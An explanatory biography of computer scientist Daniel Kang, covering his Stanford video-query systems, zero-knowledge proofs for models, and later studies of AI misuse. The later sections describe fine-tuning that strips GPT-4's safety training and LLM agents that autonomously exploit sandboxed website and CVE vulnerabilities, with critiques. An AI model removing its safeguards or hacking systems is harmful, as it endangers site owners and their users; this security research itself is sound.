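# Daniel Kang: From Data Systems Research at Stanford to AI Security at Illinois

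## Education and Stanford research on querying video, to 2022

Daniel Kang is a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC). His best-known work measures what AI agents can do in cybersecurity. He previously worked on databases, and his Stanford doctorate, finished in December 2022, was on answering questions about video and other raw data with little computation and a known margin of error. A large language model (LLM), such as GPT-4, is a neural network that learns from text to generate text and code. An AI agent is a language model set up to plan and act over many steps, using tools such as a browser. A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do what the software's owner did not intend to allow. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems.

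### Education

According to the short biography he kept online as a graduate student, Kang earned a bachelor's degree and a master of engineering at MIT, with a thesis in computational biology, and then a second master's at Cambridge, in statistics and probability, on a Churchill scholarship. At Stanford he joined the DAWN lab, where the data systems researchers Peter Bailis and Matei Zaharia became his advisers. In his doctoral dissertation, *Efficient and Accurate Systems for Querying Unstructured Data*, Kang (2022) recalled entering through a programme in which new students try out several research groups. He found the first a poor fit and thought of leaving before he tried working with Bailis and Zaharia. The statistics he studied at Cambridge was useful at Stanford, since most of what he built there was essentially a sampling scheme with a database interface.

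### Why running a model on every frame was too expensive

By the mid-2010s, neural networks could identify cars and people in a picture about as well as a human could. The obvious way to analyze a video was to run a network on each of its many frames. In *NoScope*, Kang, Emmons and colleagues (2017) reported that the fastest accurate detectors processed 30 to 80 frames a second on a graphics processor (GPU) that cost about $4,000, so a single live camera could require a whole GPU. Slower networks were more accurate. One of them, Mask R-CNN, processed 3 frames a second, and in *BlazeIt*, Kang, Bailis and Zaharia (2018) calculated that running it on 100 camera-months of footage would take eight decades of GPU time.

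Kang estimated in his dissertation that analysing a month of video from 100 street corners would cost $380,000 on rented machines, $18 million through a commercial vision service and $630 million with human labellers. If the same facts were already in a table, querying them would cost about four cents.

Ordinary databases answer queries quickly by computing summaries and indexes ahead of time. Unstructured data (video, images, audio and text) can't be indexed this way until a model or a person has interpreted it. Kang split this work between an oracle and a proxy model. The oracle is an accurate but slow model, or a human labeller, whose answer counts as correct. The proxy is a small, fast model that approximates the oracle, so the system calls the oracle less often. The hard part is keeping the proxy's mistakes out of the answer, and the method for doing so differed with the kind of query.

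### A cascade for yes-or-no questions

NoScope handles the simplest kind of query, whether an object such as a bus is in view at each moment of a recording. The user specifies the object, the video, a reference network as the oracle (YOLOv2 in the experiments), and acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives. NoScope runs the reference network on a stretch of the video to collect labels. It uses those labels to build a cascade, a chain of models that starts with the one needing the least computation and stops as soon as one can decide whether the object is in the frame.

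The first link, a difference detector, computes the mean squared difference between the pixels of the current frame and a comparison image, which is either an average of empty frames or the frame from a set time earlier. If the difference is below a threshold, the current frame takes the comparison image's label. A variant divides the frame into blocks and weights them, so that a traffic light changing colour does not register as an event.

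Frames that do differ go to a specialised model, a network with only two or four convolutional layers, trained to recognise one object in one video. It can be this small because buses appear from only a few angles in a fixed camera's video, whereas a general network has to recognise thousands of objects from any side. NoScope records "no bus" if the model's confidence score is below a lower threshold and "bus" if it is above an upper one. It sends the frames in between to the full reference network.

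An optimizer chooses the parts and sets the thresholds. It trains 24 variants of the small network, logs the score that each gives to held-out frames, and sweeps through the threshold settings that keep both error rates within the user's limits. From these it picks the cascade with the lowest expected time per frame:

s·T₁ + s·d·T₂ + s·d·u·T₃

Here s is the fraction of frames that the system checks (it can skip some at regular intervals), d is the fraction of checked frames in which the detector finds a change, and u is the fraction of those changed frames that the small model cannot classify confidently. T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the running times of the detector, the small model and the reference network. The search must be repeated for each camera. When Kang and colleagues swapped the best small-network designs between a street at night and a Taipei junction, and retrained each on its new scene,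 throughput fell by a factor of 1.25 to 3.

An example with invented percentages shows where the savings come from. An hour of video at 30 frames a second has 108,000 frames. If the detector drops 90% of them and the small model settles 95% of the remaining 10,800, the reference network has to process only 540 frames, or one in 200. Kang's dissertation gives speeds of roughly 100,000 frames a second for the detector, 27,000 for the small model and 80 for the reference network. At those speeds the cascade takes about 8 seconds, compared with 22.5 minutes for YOLOv2 alone. The reference network accounts for nearly 7 of those 8 seconds.

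On real footage from fixed cameras, NoScope answered yes-or-no queries at 265 to 15,500 times real time, with a 1 to 5% loss in accuracy. But YOLOv2 alone already ran at more than twice real time. NoScope was 40 to 5,400 times faster than YOLOv2 at 99% of its accuracy. At the busy Taipei junction, the detector could discard little because something is always moving, and the speed-up without loss of accuracy was about 30 times.

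Two measurement choices make these results look better. "Accuracy" means agreement with the reference network, and a window of 30 frames counts as correct if the two agree on 28 of them. Kang and colleagues allowed this tolerance because YOLOv2 itself often missed objects in plain view. The timings also exclude video decoding. One hardware decoder on the test GPU handled around 4,000 small frames a second, about 130 times real time, so decoding compressed footage would limit the speed long before the cascade reached its maximum. Kang returned to this problem in 2021 with a system called Smol, after finding that preparing images could take up to 23 times as long as running the network on them.

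### Counting with a control variate

A filter that discards frames without cars does little to speed up counting if 90% of frames contain one. BlazeIt lets users ask counting questions in an extension of SQL, the standard database language, and specify a margin of error. For example, a user can ask for the average number of cars per frame to within 0.1 at 95% confidence.

Random sampling can answer that by running the oracle on randomly chosen frames and taking the mean, and the number of frames needed grows with the variance of the count. BlazeIt tries to do better by training a small network to count cars. If the network is accurate enough on held-out frames, BlazeIt returns the network's average count over the whole video. Otherwise, it uses the network as a control variate, an established statistical technique that, as far as Kang and his colleagues knew, nobody had yet applied to database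 queries or video analytics.

Let m be the oracle's count on a random frame and a the small network's count on the same frame. The small network is cheap enough to run on every frame, so its exact average over the video, α, is available. The estimator is

m̂ = m + c·(a − α)

The term in brackets averages out to zero, so m̂ has the same expected value as m for any choice of c. The best choice is c = −Cov(m, a)/Var(a), and it gives

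Var(m̂) = (1 − ρ²)·Var(m)

where ρ is the correlation between the two counts. Suppose the small network counts an average of four cars in the sampled frames but three over the whole video. Then the sample has caught busier moments than usual, and the formula pulls the estimate down. With ρ = 0.9 the factor is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Only 19% of the variance remains, and the oracle needs to see about a fifth as many frames for the same margin. With ρ = 0.5, 75% of the variance remains and the trick is hardly worth the trouble. A bad proxy therefore makes the query slower, but the error bound still holds.

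BlazeIt answered counting queries up to 14 times faster than earlier approximate methods. Some of that speedup comes from cases in which the small network answers alone. In *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data*, a monograph surveying the field, Kang (2025) reports a gain of up to five times from using control variates instead of random sampling, about what a correlation of 0.9 would give.

The same small network also speeds up a search for a few examples, such as ten frames with at least one bus and five cars. BlazeIt ranks the frames by the network's confidence and runs the oracle on them in that order until it has found ten. This was up to 83 times faster than the next best method, and the oracle has confirmed every frame returned.

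### Why a proxy cannot guarantee a search

Finding every instance of a rare event is harder than finding ten. Kang's usual example came from the Stanford laboratory of Tadashi Fukami, which studies how hummingbirds carry bacteria between flowers. The biologists had filmed bushes at the Jasper Ridge preserve from six viewpoints, collecting a total of about nine months of footage, or 1.4 billion frames. Fewer than one in a thousand frames showed a hummingbird. Of the frames their motion detectors returned, only about 2% showed one, a measure called precision. The biologists wanted to find at least 90% of all the frames with hummingbirds, a measure called recall, with a precision above 20% if possible.

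A model's confidence may be a very poor guide to its accuracy. Kang ran Mask R-CNN over the hummingbird footage and labelled the 1,000 top-scoring clips out of about 8 million. The model's confidence was at least 98.5% on every one of them, but only 30 contained a hummingbird.

Checking the scores against a labelled sample helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the results will meet the target. NoScope and similar systems picked the cut-off that met the target in such a sample and returned everything above it. By chance alone, a cut-off that just reaches 90% in the sample will miss 90% on the full data about half the time. In *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020) repeated a search 100 times with a precision target of 90%. The usual method's precision was below 65% in more than half the runs.

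Their own algorithms, which they called SUPG, start from a stricter promise. The user sets a target γ for recall (or for precision), a budget of oracle calls and a tolerable probability of failure δ, and the set R that comes back must satisfy

Pr[Recall(R) ≥ γ] ≥ 1 − δ

SUPG scores every record with the proxy, uses the oracle budget to label a sample, and chooses a cut-off based on those labels. Unlike earlier practice, it corrects for the chance that the sample is misleading. For a recall target, SUPG computes a lower confidence bound on the matches above the cut-off and an upper bound on those below it, then lowers the cut-off until the target holds even in that pessimistic case. For a precision target, SUPG tests many possible cut-offs, so it also corrects for the chance that one of them only appears to meet the target.

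If one frame in a thousand matches, 10,000 oracle calls on random frames will find about ten matches, too few to set a cut-off with any confidence. Kang and colleagues showed that, edge cases aside, sampling each record in proportion to its proxy score does no better than uniform sampling. When the proxy's scores are confident and reliable, the best weights are proportional to the square root of the score. A record that scores 0.81 is then nine times as likely to be sampled as one that scores 0.01, rather than 81 times as likely, as it would be with weights proportional to the score itself. SUPG also samples some records uniformly in case the proxy is badly wrong.

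Returning the whole dataset always meets a recall guarantee, so a fair comparison measures precision at a given recall, or recall at a given precision. By these measures, SUPG improved results by up to 30 times. It does not guarantee both targets at once, because that could take an unlimited number of oracle calls.

As an undergraduate at MIT, Kang had met Tatsunori Hashimoto, a co-author of the SUPG paper, whom he credits as the first person to teach him how to do research. After Hashimoto moved to Stanford, the two worked together closely, on databases and other topics. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020), by Kang and Hashimoto, addresses the tendency of models that write text to imitate faulty training examples, such as summaries with facts that the article never mentioned. Loss truncation drops the examples that the model predicts least well, on the reasoning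 that many of them are noise. On a summarization task it scored 23.2 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference texts, against 22.8 for two common ways of sampling from a model. On a second task it scored 0.72 on BLEU, another overlap measure, against a baseline's 0.64. The first gain is small, but Kang and Hashimoto had not expected overlap scores to show the full benefit, since these also rise when a model reproduces the references' invented facts.

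Their joint work on queries continued with ABae (2021) and TASTI (2022). ABae computes averages over only the records that meet a condition expensive to check. TASTI is an index that produces proxy scores for many different queries without training a new small model for each.

### When the oracle is wrong

All these guarantees are relative to the oracle. If the oracle misses a pedestrian, so does the query, and a model trained on faulty labels tends to repeat the faults. This was a practical problem for makers of self-driving cars, who buy their labels from outside firms. In a public dataset from Lyft, human labellers missed a truck within 25 metres of the car.

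Kang's first remedy, in 2020, was the model assertion, a short hand-written check that might, for example, flag a car that vanishes for a single frame and then returns. Someone has to think of each kind of error, write the code and decide how serious a violation is. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) used a company's existing labels to automate part of this work. Co-authors Nikos Arechiga and Sudeep Pillai worked at the Toyota Research Institute.

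Their system, Fixy, takes in the boxes that human labellers and detection models have drawn around objects. It groups boxes that overlap at one moment and links them over time into tracks. The user supplies a few measurable features, such as a box's volume or an object's speed, each in a few lines of code. Fixy learns from past labels which values are usual, such as a car's speed being more likely to be 30 miles an hour than 300, and scores every track by its plausibility. How it uses the scores to rank tracks depends on the type of error the user wants to find. A highly plausible track that only the model detected is probably an object that the human missed, while an implausible one is probably a false detection. Expert auditors then work down the ranked list, since rechecking everything is impractical.

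On the Lyft data and an internal dataset, both from leading commercial labelling firms, Fixy achieved recall of up to 75% and up to twice the precision of hand-written assertions. It also caught errors the model had made with high confidence, which the usual approach of reviewing uncertain predictions misses.

### Measuring speed, and the dissertation

Kang also worked on how to compare machine-learning systems. In *Querying the World Efficiently and Reliably using Machine Learning*, an undated research statement from the Stanford years, Kang described being on the founding team of two benchmarks for training speed, DAWNBench and MLPerf. Developers had been reporting figures such as the time to process one small batch of data, but a change that shortens this time can also leave the model needing more batches or never reaching the same quality. DAWNBench introduced time-to-accuracy, the total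 time a system takes to train a model to a set level of accuracy. By this measure, optimizations that looked good separately sometimes gave smaller speed-ups when combined. MLPerf, a consortium of companies and researchers, adopted the metric. Years later, Kang and Zaharia returned to the question of whether benchmarks measure what people care about, this time for AI agents.

Kang's December 2022 dissertation brings together the query systems and the error-finding tools. Zaharia signed it as primary adviser and Hashimoto as co-adviser, and the acknowledgements name Bailis as a third adviser. It argues that people should be able to query unstructured data in a high-level language, and that automatic optimization can make the answers fast and statistically reliable enough for this to be practical. The experiments support the claim about speed well, at least for the fixed cameras and batch processing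 that most of them used. The statistical guarantees hold for SUPG, BlazeIt and ABae but not for NoScope, which is best-effort. The evidence for practicality is weaker, because although Kang reported deployments at an autonomous-vehicle company and on the hummingbird footage, the dissertation describes the use of SUPG for the hummingbirds as still in progress.

Some of those cost figures are now out of date. At the price Kang's 2025 monograph gives for object detection on a rented GPU, processing the month of video from 100 street corners would cost roughly $6,000. The monograph describes how the field has since adopted language models, with "semantic operators" that let a user define a filter or a join in plain English. Kang finds that such systems are still far less common than ordinary databases, because the models are also expensive and it remains hard to say precisely what a query means.

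## Berkeley, Illinois and the turn to AI misuse, 2022 to 2023

Kang's dissertation is dated December 2022, but by that September he was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, working with the computer scientist Ion Stoica in the Sky lab. The Illinois computer science department had also hired him by then, announcing in *12 New Faculty Add to Expertise in Research and Education* (Seidlitz, 2022) that he would start as an assistant professor in August 2023.

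Illinois was hiring a data systems researcher. Seidlitz described the focus of Kang's research as "making analytics with machine learning (ML) easy for scientists and analysts to use" and did not mention security. The newcomer who worked on zero-knowledge proofs was the cryptographer David Heath. In his research statement from Stanford, Kang wrote mostly about queries and did not raise the misuse of AI. The closest he came was a paper with Jacob Steinhardt, Yi Sun and others on how well models withstand kinds of attack that were not in their training.

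### What a proof about a model establishes

A month after the announcement, Kang released a paper in cryptography, a new field for him. It addresses a problem for customers who buy a model's predictions. The company selling them runs the model on its own machines, so customers cannot tell whether it used the advertised model, used a cheaper one or made up the answer. They could check if the company gave them the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does, but companies treat weights as trade secrets.

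A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing beyond its truth. Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, applied such proofs to deep neural networks (DNNs). Stoica and Sun were the other two authors. They treat the model as a function

y = f(x; w)

where x is the input, w the weights and y the output. The company first publishes a hash of w, a short fingerprint that no one can feasibly match with different weights. It can then attach a proof to any answer, showing that it knows weights which fit that fingerprint and which turn x into y. The customer checks the proof without seeing the weights or any intermediate step. The company can also hide the input behind a hash, if the input is a private photograph, say. The architecture, meaning the number and kinds of layers, stays public.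 Anyone can check the proof later without the company's cooperation, so a third party can settle a dispute.

Producing the proof takes the most computing power. The prover has to lay out the whole computation in a grid of whole numbers, modulo a 254-bit prime, and show that the cells satisfy a set of equations. Multiplication fits this well because one equation, a·b − c = 0, can cover many rows. Neural networks also need fractions, division and steps such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The grid cannot express these directly, and imitating floating-point arithmetic in it would take far too much computation. Kang and his co-authors therefore used a network with 8-bit integer weights, wrote one equation to handle the sums of products that make up most layers, and replaced the ReLU and its rescaling with a lookup table that many layers share.

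They tested this on MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, using ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Earlier proofs had covered only toy datasets, such as handwritten digits. The most accurate version had the right label among its five best guesses 79.2% of the time. Its proof was under 6 kilobytes and took 41 minutes to produce on a large rented server and 10.27 seconds to verify. A smaller version, with 59.1% accuracy, took under three minutes to prove and 0.74 seconds to verify. Kang and colleagues estimated that earlier systems would have taken about 10 to 1,000 times as long to produce a proof for the smaller version. They based this estimate on published figures because they could not reproduce those systems.

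These timings leave out hashing the model's weights, which roughly doubles the time. The hash is what makes the proof useful, because without it a proof shows only that the company knows some weights that give the stated answer, and the company could switch models between customers.

However, a customer can ask for proofs of only a random sample of answers, as in Kang's work on queries. Checking 366 predictions costs about $61 and bounds the share of falsified ones at 1% with 95% confidence, no matter how many predictions the customer buys. Google's vision service charged $1,500 for a million images, so the check would add about 4% to that bill. This estimate generously assumes that Google's model is as cheap to prove as the smallest MobileNet.

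Customers might also want proof of a model's accuracy before buying. The company first commits to its weights and the customer to a test set, and both put money in escrow. The customer then reveals the test, and the company must prove its model's answers or lose its deposit. Because the company commits to the weights before seeing the test, it cannot tune the model to the questions. Confirming accuracy to within five percentage points requires 600 images and costs about $100, while confirming it to within one point requires nearly 15,000 images and costs $2,495. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a later study of weaknesses in this kind of certification, found the core design correct and not vulnerable to the data-forging attacks that defeat some other protocols.

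### More kinds of model

The 2022 method suited image classifiers. *ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024), which Kang and Stoica co-authored, presents a compiler that turns many kinds of model into provable form, including language models and recommenders. The compiler must choose among many equivalent layouts of the grid, and the choice can change the proving time by a factor of up to 24.

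Choosing a layout is hard partly because the number of rows must be a power of two, so one row too many doubles the grid. Suppose that a grid of 2²⁰ rows, about a million, has 100 rows free and the model needs one more ReLU. A lookup table would add three columns to the entire grid. Breaking the number into bits with equations already in place takes only 32 rows, which fit, so it requires less computation. With 2¹⁸ ReLUs, the same method would need 2²³ rows, and the table may require less. ZKML simulates the layouts, estimates the computation each requires and picks the one that requires the least, much as NoScope's optimizer did with its cascades. For the largest model, this took about three minutes, while trying every layout would have taken an estimated twelve days.

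| Model | Weights | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten-digit classifier | 8,100 | 2.5 seconds | 0.007 seconds |
| Part of Twitter's recommender | 48.1 million | 6 minutes | 0.02 seconds |
| MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | 20 minutes | 0.02 seconds |
| Small image generator | 19.5 million | 60 minutes | 0.09 seconds |
| Distilled GPT-2 | 81.3 million | 61 minutes | 18.7 seconds |

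The number of weights in a model is a poor predictor of the time and hardware a proof needs. The Twitter model has 14 times as many weights as MobileNet but does about a sixth of the arithmetic, and its proof took less than a third of the time on a machine half the size. Distilled GPT-2, a compressed version of an early language model, was the largest model that Chen and colleagues could prove with a terabyte of memory. They did not formally prove that the grid computes the same function as the original model, so an error in the translation could produce a valid proof of the wrong computation. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) later presented a compiler that accumulates many proofs in parallel.

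### Auditing how a model was trained

A proof about one answer doesn't show where the model's weights came from. A publisher may want to know whether a company trained a model on its books, while the company may want to keep its data private. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica, Sun, Hashimoto and Kang (2024) proposed a system for this problem, called ZkAudit, in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. The company publishes hashes of its training data and final weights, with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor then submits a function, such as a test for a particular copyrighted work, and the company returns the result with a proof that it ran the function on the same data and weights.

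Training is much harder to prove than a single answer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, puts this down to the length of training, its randomness and its far greater complexity. Precision is another obstacle. Each training step changes a weight by a small amount, and the whole-number arithmetic of 2022, which rounded down, can erase the change. Suppose a step calls for a change of 82/100 of the smallest unit. Rounding down gives 0, and the model learns nothing from that step. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues instead rounded a/c to the nearest whole number b, which they enforced with the equation

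2a + c = 2c·b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

For a = 82 and c = 100, the left side is 264, so b is 1, r is 64, and the change is not lost. This raised accuracy by up to 11%. However, each additional bit of precision nearly doubled the proving time. A training step on one image took 47.5 seconds to prove at the lowest setting and 328 seconds with three more bits. Auditing a whole model cost as little as $10 for a simple recommender and $108 for an image classifier.

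These proofs cannot certify that a model is safe. A proof can show that a model produced a particular answer, even if that answer is dangerous. An auditor can ask only for properties that someone can write as a function, and nobody has such a function for safety. If F is a score on a safety benchmark, the proof guarantees the score but does not fix any gaps in the benchmark. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also acknowledge that ZkAudit does not protect against poisoned data, which an attacker has altered to corrupt the model. When training starts from a public pre-trained model, the proof covers only the later training.

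These proofs could still help outside evaluators confirm that they tested the model a company actually uses. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, a funder focused partly on risks from advanced AI, recommended $615,000 for Kang to research this use, according to Longterm Wiki's page *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign*.

### ChatGPT and misuse by non-experts

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between Kang's first zero-knowledge paper and his arrival at Illinois. He later gave it as his reason for moving into security. He told Adams (2024), in *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*, that it became apparent with the first version that this would be "a big deal for nonexperts".

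The dates fit his account. On 11 February 2023, less than three months after the release, he and five co-authors posted a study of dual use, the potential for one technology to be used for both good and harm. His co-authors were old and new colleagues: Hashimoto and Matei Zaharia from the Stanford work, Stoica from Berkeley, and Xuechen Li and Carlos Guestrin, also at Stanford. In the study, *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) estimated that a language model could write a scam email for $0.0064 to $0.016, while paying a person to write one might cost as much as $0.10.

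By those figures, the machine is 6 to 16 times cheaper than a human writer. The ratio is rough because the human price is an upper figure based on a 2007 source. It also covers only the writing, and a fraudster has other costs. The argument doesn't depend on a precise ratio, since cheaper messages make it worthwhile to approach people who would not have repaid the effort before. Kang had also priced computations in his video work to show scientists what they could afford, and here he applied the same approach to criminals.

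In November 2023, Zhan, Fang, Bindu, Gupta, Hashimoto and Kang reported in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* that further training could undo GPT-4's safety training, known as RLHF. Hashimoto also co-wrote the other 2023 misuse study, the first zero-knowledge paper and ZkAudit. He and Kang had first worked together on language models in their 2020 paper on text generation. Zhan, Fang, Bindu and Gupta also went on to work on the 2024 studies of agents.

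Kang's turn to AI misuse probably had causes besides ChatGPT, since the robustness paper and the first zero-knowledge paper both came before it and both assume that someone may cheat. The possible cheater is the company running the model in the zero-knowledge work and the user in the misuse studies. Kang pursued both lines of research for some time. In May 2023, *Fortune* covered cryptography as a check on AI in *These researchers are terrified of A.I* (Weiss, 2023). Kang, still an "incoming" professor, predicted there that within five years people would want transparency into how algorithms behave. That September, a month after he reached Illinois, he explained how cryptography could avoid a trade-off between privacy and authenticity in *Cryptography Will Revolutionize AI Data Privacy with Daniel Kang*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

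### Early funding

Kang received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with AI risk, before he studied misuse. Seidlitz's announcement of September 2022 listed Google and Open Philanthropy among Kang's supporters, and Kang also lists the National Science Foundation and Emergent Ventures in an online biography. In one small early payment, which it filed under potential risks from advanced AI, Open Philanthropy paid Kang, Steinhardt, Sun and Alex Zhai $2,351 for technology costs in research on robustness to unforeseen attacks.

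The first large grant for hacking research was $800,000 for Kang to lead the development of benchmarks measuring how well LLM agents can hack. Open Philanthropy recommended it after a call for proposals on measuring how well agents perform consequential real-world tasks. Good Ventures' *University of Illinois Foundation* dates the award to January 2024, a month before the press reported Kang's first study of agents that hack websites. The experiments were therefore probably under way before the award, and Kang had probably proposed the benchmarks in 2023.

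## Experiments on AI agents and hacking, 2024

Richard Fang, Rohan Bindu, Akul Gupta and Qiusi Zhan, all at Illinois, were Kang's main co-authors on the hacking experiments. Fang was first author of the February and April 2024 papers, which Bindu and Gupta co-wrote. All three also worked on the third study, from its first version in June 2024 to its publication in 2026. Zhan co-wrote the February paper and the June version of the third study. Zhan was also first author of InjecAgent, a March 2024 benchmark for indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in content an agent reads, meant to turn it against its user).

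### Websites built to be broken into

The 2023 misuse studies were about text that a model produces, which a person still has to put to use. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, tested whether an agent could break into a website without human help and without knowing its vulnerabilities in advance. They built working websites with databases in a sandbox cut off from real users. The sites had 15 vulnerabilities, and the team rated four easy, six medium and five hard. One of the easy ones was a basic SQL injection, in which text that a visitor enters reaches the site's database as a command. The hard ones included a flaw that required combining two kinds of attack.

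The agent could operate a browser, use a terminal, run Python code and consult six public documents on web hacking. The team instructed it to be creative, follow promising leads to the end and try something else after a failure. The program took as few as 85 lines of code. An attempt succeeded if the agent reached a set goal, such as stealing private user data, within ten minutes. The team ran five attempts on each flaw with ten models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and eight open models, whose weights anyone can download.

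GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 flaws (73.3%) at least once in five attempts. Of its 75 attempts, 32 (42.7%) succeeded. Fang and colleagues treated the 73.3% figure as the main result because an attacker needs to succeed only once. GPT-3.5 exploited one flaw, and the open models exploited none.

If every flaw had been equally hard, a success rate of p = 0.427 per attempt would have given a five-attempt score of

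1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 0.94

The agent's successes were uneven. Of the 11 flaws it exploited, it succeeded on two easy ones in every attempt and on three only once. It never exploited four others. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a flaw will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so the total of 11 could easily have been one or two lower.

Without the documents and instructions, GPT-4's five-attempt score dropped to 13%, about two flaws. The best open model, OpenChat 3.5, tried the right kind of attack 25.3% of the time but could not adjust to the website's responses.

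Fang and colleagues also compared the agent's cost with a human analyst's. They gave $9.81 as the cost of attempting a hack, but that is the average cost of a success. An attempt cost $4.19 on average, and dividing that by the success rate of 42.7% gives $9.81. They put the analyst's cost at about $80, assuming five checks of 20 minutes each at $50 an hour. The 20 minutes was the team's guess after doing several of the hacks by hand. The eightfold gap depends heavily on the assumed five checks. An analyst who needed only two would cost $33, and one who needed a single check would cost $17, less than twice as much as the agent. The agent's cost per success also varied widely between flaws. A flaw that it exploited one time in five would cost about $21 per success, and it never managed to exploit four of the flaws.

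The team then picked about 50 live websites that looked old and poorly maintained. GPT-4 found one flaw, which was of little use to a thief because the site held no personal information. The team could not reach the site's creator to report it. Even at one run per site, the search would have cost about $210.

The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) argued in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* that the paper proved much less than its title claimed. He pointed out that ordinary tools such as sqlmap and Burp already find and exploit the same kinds of flaw by brute force. Fang and colleagues had not compared their agent with any of them. They had also said little about how complex their test sites were, and Rohlf read the result on live sites as a sign that the test sites were too easy. The missing comparison is the more damaging point, because the experiment shows that GPT-4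 could carry out these attacks, which was new for a language model, but not that it gave an attacker anything the existing tools did not.

### Published flaws in real software

In their next paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) called the February sites "toy" websites and moved to real software. They studied one-day vulnerabilities, which are public but not yet patched on every system, and asked whether an agent could turn the public description of a flaw into a working attack.

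Fourteen of the 15 flaws came from the CVE catalogue of known software flaws. They affected websites, Python packages and a program for running software in isolated containers. Eight had CVE severity ratings of high or critical. The other flaw was ACIDRain, an attack on the way online shops handle simultaneous transactions, which Kang's former adviser Peter Bailis had described with Todd Warszawski in 2017. Thieves had used a form of it to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. The team reproduced all 15 flaws in a sandbox and tested the same ten models on them, again with five attempts per flaw. The agent now had web search as well as a browser and a terminal.

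With the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in five attempts and succeeded in 40% of single attempts. The other nine models and two open-source scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, exploited none. The scanner tests partly provided the baseline Rohlf had asked for, but the scanners could not be run on several types of flaw in the set, so their zero partly reflects which flaws the team chose to test. One of GPT-4's two failures was on a web application that it could not navigate. The other had a detailed description in Chinese, which the team thought might have confused an agent with English instructions.

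Fifteen flaws is a small sample. Even if they had been drawn at random, 13 successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The sample was also not random, because the team could use only open-source software and flaws it managed to reproduce.

When the team removed the description, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 flaws (7%), down from 13. That drop is too large to be chance, and Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it. The agent tended to pick one type of attack and try variations of it without going back to consider others. It was not giving up early, since it took an average of 21.3 steps without the description and 24.3 with it.

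Another of their figures complicates that conclusion. Without the description, GPT-4 still identified the right vulnerability in five of the 15 cases, but exploited only one of those five. This suggests that the description, or the pages it led to, gave the agent more information than just which flaw to look for, though five cases are too few to be sure.

Rohlf centred a second critique, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), on this point. He reported finding public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them a few lines long and linked from the official database entry. An agent with web search could have looked them up. The team had noted that 11 of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and that GPT-4 exploited nine of those. The model could not have memorised the answers for those nine, but it could have found them online during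 the test. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, it failed because a necessary detail appeared only in the public exploits. He concluded that the agent was an "intelligent scanner and crawler" that combined existing pieces of code.

Rohlf's reading fits what Kang told The Register that April, that the agents could follow links in the CVE descriptions, though one failed attempt with one flaw proves little. Fang and colleagues did not report a run with the description but no web search, which would have settled the question. Criminals can search the web too, so companies have the same reason to patch quickly whether or not the agent relied on published exploits. The question matters more for another claim, as Fang and colleagues also cautiously suggested that GPT-4 had an "emergent capability" that smaller models lacked. If the agent was mostly copying published exploits,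 the result is weak evidence that it could devise attacks.

Shanchieh Yang, a research director at the Rochester Institute of Technology's cybersecurity institute, told Gregory (2024) in an interview for IBM that the 87% figure was probably overstated. He said it depended on how many times the team had tried, and that as a reviewer he would reject the claim as too general. The paper reports both the number of tries and the 40% success rate for a single attempt, so his first objection is about which number the team chose to advertise. His objection that the claim is too general is fair, given the sample.

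### Flaws the agent was not told about

The third study addressed the problem of the agent fixating on one type of attack. Kang's group first released it in June 2024 and later published a revised version, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026), with Yuxuan Zhu as first author. The group divided the work among several agents. A planner explores the website and decides what to try and on which pages. A manager then chooses among six specialists and passes on information from earlier runs. Four of the specialists each handle one kind of flaw, the fifth operates the ZAP scanner and the sixth is a generalist. A specialist that fails can stop, because the planner is responsible for going back to try something else.

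In one recorded run, the specialist in script injection logged in on its first attempt and then gave up. On its second attempt it exploited a flaw other than the catalogued one, and on its third it exploited the catalogued one. By then the system had learned enough about the site to send a different specialist to the administration page, where that specialist exploited a second catalogued flaw.

The test set contained 14 web vulnerabilities of at least medium severity, all published after GPT-4's training data ended. The researchers checked that the agents did not search for the flaws online, which removes the main doubt about the April result. The team of GPT-4 agents exploited six of the 14 flaws (42%) within five attempts and succeeded in 18% of single attempts. Both open models failed to exploit any of the flaws, as did ZAP, Metasploit and MetaGPT, a general-purpose system of cooperating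 agents.

Zhu and colleagues report an improvement of up to 4.3 times over earlier agent frameworks. That figure comes from comparing single attempts with those of the April agent when it had no description. Over five attempts the improvement was 2.0 times, or about six flaws against three. The April agent with a description still outperformed the team without one by a factor of 1.8. The division of labour clearly helped, because when the researchers removed the planner and manager and picked specialists at random, the single-attempt success rate fell by a factor of 13.

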